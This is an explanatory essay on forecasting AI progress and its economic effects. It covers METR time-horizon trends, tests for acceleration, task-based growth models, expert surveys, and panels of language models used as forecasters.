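Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 12-hour horizon. Reaching 1,000 hours from there would take log₂(1,000 / 12), or about 6.4, doublings. That would happen in August 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in May 2028 if it takes 131 days, and in July 2029 if it takes 197 days. Barry's correction for errors in the human times lowers the starting point to about 7 hours 40 minutes, which would delay the August 2027 date by only two months. Long-range forecasts therefore depend much more on the assumed doubling time than on how each horizon is measured.

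### Why different curves fit the same past

Trends can look alike until just before they separate. Suppose the time horizon *h* follows a logistic curve over time and will level off at a ceiling *K*. Let *E* be the exponential curve that matches its early growth. The ratio between them is

h / E = 1 − h / K.

When the horizon has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, a gap far too small for METR to detect. Even halfway to the ceiling, it is below the exponential by a factor of 2, which is within the error of many single measurements. After that the curves separate quickly. Two doubling times past the halfway point, the exponential is at four times the ceiling, while the actual horizon is at 80% of the ceiling and growing slowly.

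Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to spot early. If a small upward bend adds a tenth of a doubling after one year, the horizon is 7% longer than the exponential predicts. If the bend is quadratic, its effect grows with the square of time, so after five years it adds two and a half doublings, and the horizon is almost six times as long as the exponential predicts.

Moss fitted four trends to METR's data, and all four fit about equally well. The table shows when each trend reaches two thresholds at 50% success.

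| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three trends reach the one-month horizon within a year of one another, but they reach the longer one more than two and a half years apart. METR's staff objected that Moss had left out systems from before 2024 and that most of the curves would fit those systems badly. METR had compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends on systems from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Moss then added the older systems, and the four trends still fitted about equally well, though none closely followed the visible bend in the data. Older data can rule out a curve that doesn't match past progress, but they may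 be of little use for estimating the present pace if the pace has changed.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that growth is levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025 and found that growth had already begun to slow, with the turning point in June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage, as they acknowledge, because they fitted it to the horizons directly, while METR fits its curve to their logarithms. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and they tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

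Later results did not fit this curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, and METR's estimates for leading systems in mid-2025 were around 100 minutes, so the ceiling should have been a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours.

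Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves can keep growing rapidly as long as new ones take over from those that level off. Fitted to METR's data, the model stayed close to the exponential until early July 2026 and then flattened. This forecast of a plateau in 2026 was wrong. METR published new measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The model's general idea could still be right, since Ge and colleagues had said that another breakthrough would prolong the growth.

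A doubling time of 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward, and could not keep doing so once it used a large share of their computing power. When curves fit the data equally well, forecasters need a reason like this, from outside the data, to prefer one. However, the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November.

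### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. One consisted of separate lines for systems with and without reasoning.

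Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and predicted the later data, then added one observation and repeated the test. Before seeing the results, it chose average error over the next six months as its main criterion. It also prepared the data in four ways, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Performance jumped when reasoning models arrived, and progress was two to three times as fast among them as among non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not specifically trained their models for. But it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a real change.

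The three positive results are not fully independent. They mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The ECI and the time horizon are also closely related. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that Anthropic's version of the index explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. It predicted a horizon of 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from the index alone. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The prediction is inside the interval, but this is a weak test because METR's longest task at the time was 30 hours.

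To find the best curves for each measure, Epoch AI compared them repeatedly, each time leaving out one observation, or a tenth of the data for daily series. The set of best performers included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves with accelerating growth remained, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but gave no precise rate. This is a sensible way to choose members for an ensemble because it drops curves that predict badly without treating a narrow win as decisive. However, it doesn't show how likely each remaining curve is to hold in the future, and the two-line model can't be used to predict when the pace will next change.

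Which curves stay in the ensemble also depends on which AI systems are in the data. By late 2026, results from public Claude models alone were compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly after the jump, which made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR included them when it estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. A forecaster with only the public results had good reason to keep the single-jump curve.

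## Forecasting adoption, jobs and economic growth with several models

To forecast AI's economic effects, a forecaster has to estimate what AI will be able to do, and then how widely people will use it, how much it will save them, and how companies and workers will respond. Each added step brings more uncertainty, and the data arrive slowly, so economic forecasts differ much more than forecasts of benchmark scores. Published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

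### Exposure scores and unemployment

An *exposure score* is a rating of how much AI could affect an occupation's tasks. Researchers have produced these scores for more than a decade, using very different methods. Frey and Osborne combined data on occupational skills with judgements about which occupations computers could take over entirely. Webb compared occupations' tasks with the text of technology patents. Eloundou and colleagues had people and a language model rate what language models could do.

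Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a dozen scores against US unemployment records for 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupation group, state and month, they calculated

unemployment risk = people on unemployment benefits / (people on unemployment benefits + people employed).

They did not rely on employment figures because those can hide job losses. If a company replaces workers who can't use a new tool with workers who can, its employment stays the same even though people have lost their jobs. In the data, an occupation's share of employment had a correlation of only −0.13 with its unemployment risk.

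The scores barely agreed. On average, one score explained 11.1% of the variation in another. Some pairs were negatively correlated; for example, occupations that Webb rated as highly exposed to software tended to rank low on an older measure of computer use. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. All the scores together explained 29.8%. When Frank and colleagues added them to a model that already accounted for education, skills, state, year and month, the explained share rose by 18.1 points, from 57.4% to 75.5%. The preprint (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023), which lacked the published version's score for language models, reported 29.1% and 18.3 points, with the same conclusion.

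A simple case shows why weakly related scores gain so much from being combined. Suppose two scores each have a correlation *r* with unemployment risk and a correlation *ρ* with each other. The best weighted combination of the two explains

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ).

If *r* is 0.3, each score alone explains 9% of the variation in the outcome. Two nearly identical scores, with *ρ* at 0.9, explain 9.5% together. Two unrelated scores explain 18%, and two with a correlation of −0.5 explain 36%. Disagreement between scores is therefore useful, as long as each score correlates with the outcome.

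This only works because a regression fitted the weights to the unemployment data. Some of the weights are negative. Frey and Osborne's score is almost useless alone, but it has one of the larger weights in the full model, and that weight is negative. With everything else held fixed, occupations scored as easier to automate had *lower* unemployment risk. A plain average would have counted the score in the opposite direction, so the combination is quite unlike an average of a dozen forecasts of the same quantity.

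The result also does not prove that technology caused the unemployment, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge. Occupations differ in many ways unrelated to AI. Building work is seasonal, for instance, so builders may claim benefits more often regardless of technology. The controls covered skills and education but had no separate term for each occupation group. With about two dozen groups and a dozen scores, a regression can easily reproduce lasting differences between occupations. The scores also improved predictions for data left out of the fit, but if those data were chosen at random, the same occupations appeared in both the fitted and the left-out data, and the test could not detect this problem.

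The study is even weaker evidence about today's AI. Its data end in 2020, before the first widely used chatbots. It also applied every score to the whole period, so a score for language models first released in 2023 helped predict unemployment in 2010. The weights may not hold in later years. The computer-use score became steadily more predictive until 2016, then weakened, and by 2020 the relationship had reversed. The study is a good reason to consult several exposure scores, but forecasters shouldn't reuse its weights.

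Policy researchers have mostly continued to use a single model. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace how widely policy studies rely on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Those ratings count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By this measure, 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed. The reference model was GPT-4, which scores 126 on the ECI, more than 35 points below Claude Fable 5.

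Replacing GPT-4 with newer models creates a different problem, because the newer models' ratings differ from one another. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the same rating rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Averaging several models' ratings would reduce the dependence on any one of them, but it would not fix rules that are too vague for such jobs.

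Lund and colleagues recommend four improvements: ensembles, exposure scores that researchers update as AI improves, models of how tasks depend on one another, and measures of what workers want and how well they could adapt. Measures of adaptability matter because a high exposure score doesn't necessarily mean hardship. In the US, workers in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills than other workers.

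### One growth formula with different inputs

Many growth forecasts also start from exposed tasks. They use a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving.

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied it to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs of the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper: about 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI, companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years (4.6% of all tasks), and doing so would cut labour costs on the automated tasks by 27%.

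Multiplying the three inputs gives 1.24%, but labour is only part of the cost of a task. Acemoglu's result of 0.71% implies that labour makes up about 57% of that cost, so the saving on the total cost is about 15%. Over ten years, 0.71% is 0.07 percentage points a year. A later version of the paper gives 0.66%. Acemoglu also argued that the evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that allowing for harder ones would bring the ten-year gain below 0.53%.

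Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with inputs from their own reading of the research and got a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, no single input has to change very much to produce this gap. For illustration, multiplying each of Acemoglu's three inputs by 2.1, to about 42%, 49% and 57%, would be enough. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Aghion and Bunel relied on estimates of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software, and their result varied with assumptions about adoption and profitability.

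The full range is even wider than the gap between the medians. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, put it at 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom. They consider the median of 0.68 a lower bound because the formula leaves out the possibility that AI will help produce new ideas. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. A boost like that of digital technology in the US around 2000 would add 0.8 points a year, and one like that of electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3. This comparison doesn't depend on exposure scores, but it assumes that AI will resemble one of two past cases. Anthropic applied the same accounting framework to records of how people use Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026).

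Acemoglu's weakest input is probably the estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. It comes from a study of computer vision, and the share should rise as AI becomes cheaper and more capable. Later forecasters have still used it. The table compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of an IMF forecast for Europe and of Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025).

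| Forecast | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saving | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 20% of tasks | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| IMF, Europe | 19.9% of tasks | 23% | 27% | 0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton, US | 42% of jobs | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15 points |

The IMF's annual figure is almost three times Acemoglu's, although the listed inputs are practically the same. Much of the difference comes from the IMF forecast covering five years instead of ten. Penn Wharton gets a higher figure than Acemoglu mainly because it counts more work as exposed. If 23% is too low, all three results are too low, so their agreement on a small effect is not independent support for it.

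### When automation pays for more automation

GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025), calculates the share of tasks that AI takes over, whereas the task-based formula takes that share as an input. In GATE, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers" on each of them. Output then rises, and some of the extra output pays for further investment.

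The feedback makes a large difference. With its default settings, GATE forecasts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls "far too aggressive to be plausible". Cunningham's comparison lists GATE at 30% a year and quotes GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, who did not personally expect such growth in the US within ten years.

GATE's figures are high partly because it calculates what an all-knowing planner would invest to make people as well off as possible over time, instead of modelling companies. For 2025, that was about $25 trillion. The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that year was $448 billion, less than a fiftieth as much. GATE also assumes that software can replace human labour in every task, although many tasks would need robots, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* points out. Users can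 switch on three settings, all off by default, that make investors uncertain, reduce the share of the benefit that AI developers capture from their research, or stop displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

Some of GATE's simplifications raise its growth forecasts, but leaving out AI's effect on research outside AI lowers them. Many economists regard this effect as the most important way AI could raise growth. A forecaster correcting the model would therefore have to make adjustments in both directions. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as future work. For now, GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth than for predicting when such growth might occur.

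Jones and Tonetti use a third model, in which a company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have historically improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks moved to machines and the machines improved that much faster, annual growth would rise by roughly 0.14 points, about twice Acemoglu's estimate. The bigger difference is that this gain would continue after ten years, for as long as the machines kept improving faster.

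### Fourteen forecasts side by side

Cunningham collected 14 growth forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds at most 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. The other two are GATE and a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which growth reaches 18% a year, and none of the 14 forecasts falls between 2.8 and 18.

The median forecast is 0.7 points and the mean is 4.2, using the midpoint of any forecast given as a range. The mean is higher than 12 of the 14 forecasts and far below the other two, so it doesn't match what any of the forecasters expects. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the two high forecasts are.

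The forecasts also differ in what they estimate. Some are for productivity and others for GDP, and they cover different countries. Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if machines could do all work within 20 years, without saying how likely that is. The Bank for International Settlements based the productivity assumption in its forecast partly on a Goldman Sachs forecast that is also in the table, so the two are not independent.

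Cunningham concluded that the forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about economics. The range of forecasts seems to support this. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect under 5% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assumed that it would eventually do everything. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) identifies three disputes instead: whether AI can learn tasks that lack a clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. Adoption could remain slow even if everyone agreed about AI's capabilities.

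### What experts expect at each level of capability

Published forecasts can't settle this question, because each combines one view of AI with one view of the economy. Karger and colleagues, a team from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, separated the two by asking people what would happen under fixed scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete. Only about 2.5% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited ended up in the sample, although the team reweighted the economists by experience and region to resemble those invited.

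The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into days or months.

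Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. METR's time horizon has since reached about a working week, so the software part of the moderate scenario may well arrive before 2030. The parts that involve robots are less certain.

Despite expecting substantial progress in AI, economists forecast GDP growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, hardly more than the 2.4% of the previous five years. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies take a long time to spread. Their median forecasts were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the longer term. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025.

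| Group | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. Economists expected the participation rate to drop to 59.2% by 2050 even under slow progress. The further fall to 55.0% in the rapid scenario is equivalent to about 10 million jobs. They expected little of this to show up as unemployment, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. They forecast an unemployment rate of 6% in the rapid scenario and 5% overall.

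To find out where the uncertainty comes from, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

For GDP growth up to 2030, 94.9% of the variance was within the scenarios, so knowing whether the rapid scenario will happen would remove very little uncertainty. Most of the variance was individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists made up 16.4% of the total, of which 16.1 percentage points were about what would happen within a scenario and 0.3 were about which scenario was likely. Karger and colleagues concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree mainly about how the economy will respond to AI.

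A rough calculation reproduces the 5% of variance that lies between scenarios. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth, which contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 to a total variance of 2.2. Even if they had given it a 50% chance, the share would have been only about 8%. The result therefore depends less on the scenario's probability than on the economists' belief that extremely capable AI would add only one point to growth.

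However, the calculation holds capability only partly fixed. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so in the long-term forecasts, any disagreement about AI in 2050 counts as economic disagreement too. Karger and colleagues add that people may have imagined different things under the same scenario, although the written explanations suggest this was a small problem.

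The two conclusions are also about different people. Cunningham's comparison includes models with growth of 18% or 30% a year, while few of the surveyed economists expected anything close to that, even in the rapid scenario. The economists do seem to disagree with each other mainly about the economy. They disagree with the builders of models like GATE about both automation and the economy, because GATE combines much faster automation with a much stronger economic response to it.

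The survey also offers a check on the exposure scores, because each economist ranked some occupations by how they expected employment to change up to 2030. They were most pessimistic about clerks and machine operators and most optimistic about care workers and health professionals. These rankings had no visible relationship with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The scores measure only what language models could speed up, whereas the economists also considered demand, ageing and robots, so the two should not be interchangeable. But a forecaster who used only the scores would give quite different advice about which workers to help from one who used only the rankings.

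### What adoption models add

The task-based formula gives the total gain once companies have automated everything worth automating. An adoption model adds timing. In the simplest version,

extra growth this year = total gain × rise in the share of users this year.

If the total gain is 3% and adoption rises by 5 percentage points a year, AI adds 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Doubling the speed of adoption doubles the extra growth but leaves the total gain unchanged, so two forecasts with the same end point can have very different paths. The Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that 40 to 50% of workers will use generative AI by the end of the first decade. It forecasts that AI's boost to growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

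Adoption can also explain differences between countries that have access to the same AI. The OECD forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the US and UK. In several other large economies, it expects gains up to 50% smaller, partly because it assumes companies there will adopt AI more slowly.

The data behind these models are thin. Forecasters usually base the shape of the adoption curve on a few earlier technologies, which spread at very different speeds. AI Frontiers says electricity took 40 years and computers took 20. Data on AI cover only a few years and measure different things. According to AI Frontiers, US Census data put AI use below 10% in most sectors. Cunningham's page cites a European Central Bank finding that 75% of large euro-area companies used AI, but that fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. Karger and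 colleagues started from an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US working hours in 2024. These figures could all be right, since a company counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI. The share of working hours that AI assists is the most useful measure for forecasting productivity, but also the hardest to observe.

Expert forecasts of the share of working hours that AI will assist differ widely. Economists expected 10% in 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario. For 2050, they forecast 62% in the rapid scenario, while superforecasters forecast 33%. Yet the superforecasters expected faster economic growth in that scenario than the economists did. They must either expect each assisted hour to produce much more or expect most of the growth to come from AI that works without people, which would not count towards assisted hours.

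Better adoption data would also help explain what is happening to jobs. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI became common. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young worker's employer had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should have been larger at companies that used it. Researchers could not have found this with exposure scores alone, because an occupation's score is the same at every company.

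## Using several language models as forecasters

A panel of language models can answer in minutes the kind of questions that took the experts in the growth survey hours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and give every model the same wording.
2. Ask each model for a probability, preferably several times, because a model's answer varies from run to run.
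3. Combine the probabilities, usually by taking their median or mean.
4. Score the result once the answer is known. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Researchers often save time by testing models on questions that have already resolved. Such questions can reward memory instead of forecasting if a model's training data contain the answers. Douven (2026) found in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the best commercial models' lead over smaller ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

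For the mean, a simple identity shows how much combining can help:

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean.

Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%, and it doesn't happen. Their average Brier score is 0.42, while their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.36 (lower is better). If they had given 50%, 60% and 70%, their average score would have been 0.367, and the mean forecast would still have scored 0.36. Averaging improves the score more when the models disagree more, but it doesn't remove an error they all share.

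### Twelve models against 925 people

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The questions came from a live tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus and ranged from interest rates to literary prizes. The researchers asked each model every question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening. They then compared the median of all the models' answers with the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants.

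The models' median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.20, and the human median had 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant, but 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally accurate. The study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is more than the models' 0.05 advantage over answering 50% every time.

The combined forecast beat nine of the twelve models. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. The researchers still had reason not to rely on it alone, because a crowd is useful when nobody knows which model will do best, and in an earlier tournament GPT-4 had not done significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%.

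The models also tended to overestimate the probability of "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the questions resolved "yes". Taking the median could not remove this bias because it was common among the models.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after receiving the human median. Both models' forecasts became more accurate, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human median worked slightly better, so the models had not given the human median the best weight.

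### Letting models read one another's reasoning

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether models could also learn from each other. They gave 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each group was either mixed (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) or identical (three copies of one of them). Each model answered alone, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and then answered again. In some groups all three models had the same background information, and in others each had a different part of it.

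The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply.

| Group | Background | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Different parts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
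| Identical | Different parts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by 4 to 5%, while identical groups did not improve. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the 0.0125 threshold under a standard correction for four tests. The mixed groups were also ahead by 0.024 and 0.042 before exchanging any reasoning. Using different models may therefore have helped at least as much as exchanging reasoning did.

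Using different models may help because they make different mistakes, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the study did not measure this. The study also could not show whether models gain by pooling facts. The background information had not significantly improved the first-round forecasts, so the models probably had little of value to share.

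### Choosing three models out of 25

If it matters that models make different mistakes, a forecaster could choose models for their differences before asking them for any forecasts. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) had 25 models answer 350 questions from seven tests of subjects such as mathematics, planning and science. They converted each model's written reasoning into a numerical summary and put models with similar summaries together, forming three groups of 12, 8 and 5. In a vote of all 25 models, the largest group would have almost half the votes. The researchers instead took the most typical member of each group: Qwen 2.5 72B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

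They tested this trio on 100 questions from each of two forecasting benchmarks, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. On Bench to the Future, which has yes-or-no questions, the trio was right 81% of the time and the full vote 80%. On FutureX-Past, where many answers are sets or ranked lists, the trio scored 0.302 and the full vote 0.296. The trio cost about a fifth as much to run.

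The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. A lead of one percentage point on 100 questions amounts to one question. On FutureX-Past, 32 questions ended in ties, and the choice of tie-breaking rule could change the trio's score by 0.052, almost nine times its lead. A different grouping method produced a trio that did better on Bench to the Future, with 83%, but scored 0.270 on FutureX-Past, worse than the full vote.

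The researchers also formed 1,000 trios by drawing one model at random from each of the three groups. About one in six of these did at least as well as the chosen trio on each benchmark, and the random trios did worse on average than the full vote. So covering all three styles of reasoning was not enough by itself. Choosing typical members may have helped, or the chosen trio may have done well by chance.

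### Asking models about AI's own future

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced CUSP, a test of how well models forecast scientific advances, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. In one part of the test, six models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS and GPT-4o) predicted the best score on three AI benchmarks at three future dates. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMMLU (general-knowledge questions in many languages). The table gives the lowest and highest of the six forecasts.

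| Benchmark | Record in April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 59–68% | 64–72% | 62–74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 68–75% | 72–78% | 73–82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 95.8–97.5% | 96.2–97.8% |
| MMMLU | 92.6% | 93.3–94.2% | 93.5–95.1% | 94.0–95.8% |

All six models predicted further progress on every benchmark. Their forecasts were similar for GPQA Diamond and MMMLU but varied much more for Humanity's Last Exam. Wu and colleagues interpret this wider spread as a sign that the models treat Humanity's Last Exam as a more open-ended test.

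However, much of this contrast arises because scores can't exceed 100%. GPQA Diamond had only 5.4 points left to gain in April, so the forecasts had little room to differ. For October 2026, they were 1.3 points apart, or 24% of the remaining room. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, they were 9 points apart, or 21% of the remaining room. By this measure, the models agreed no better about the nearly solved benchmark than about the hard one.

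Some forecasts were also impossible. DeepSeek R1 predicted a record of 64% on Humanity's Last Exam in April 2027 and 62% six months later, but a record score can't go down. Forecasters can catch such errors by asking a model about several dates, and should do so before counting its answer towards any agreement between models.

The October 2026 forecasts can now be scored, but doing so requires choosing whose measurements to use. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed a best score of 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2026, lower than the record Wu and colleagues reported for April. Testers use different set-ups, so a forecast based on one tester's record may look wrong when scored against another's.

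A question about OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well AI operates a computer, has a clearer answer. The record was 79.6% in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and all six models had named a later date, so the panel was unanimously wrong. Predicting too late a date was unusually easy here, because the threshold was reached a month after the starting record and there was hardly any earlier date to name.

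The models also predicted dates that were too late, on average, for past advances in eight areas of science. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. Part of this error arises because the researchers included only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, so every later advance it had to date fell within about seven months, and its forecasts could be years too late but only a few months too early. The models' true bias towards late dates is therefore probably smaller than the measured errors.

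Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background information on 100 AI advances. When judging whether each advance would happen, people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Many of the events had already happened when people answered, and some people may have half remembered the outcomes despite instructions to skip any events they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the result is a reason to test a panel of models before replacing human judges with it on AI questions.

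### What a unanimous panel is worth

Forecasts from different companies' language models are not fully independent, because the companies train the models on much of the same public text. If most of the text about an AI milestone repeats one well-known forecast, six models may all name the same year because they are repeating it, and the panel then adds little to the original publication.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. This overstates how much bad judgement the models share, because the paper defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would always have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1.

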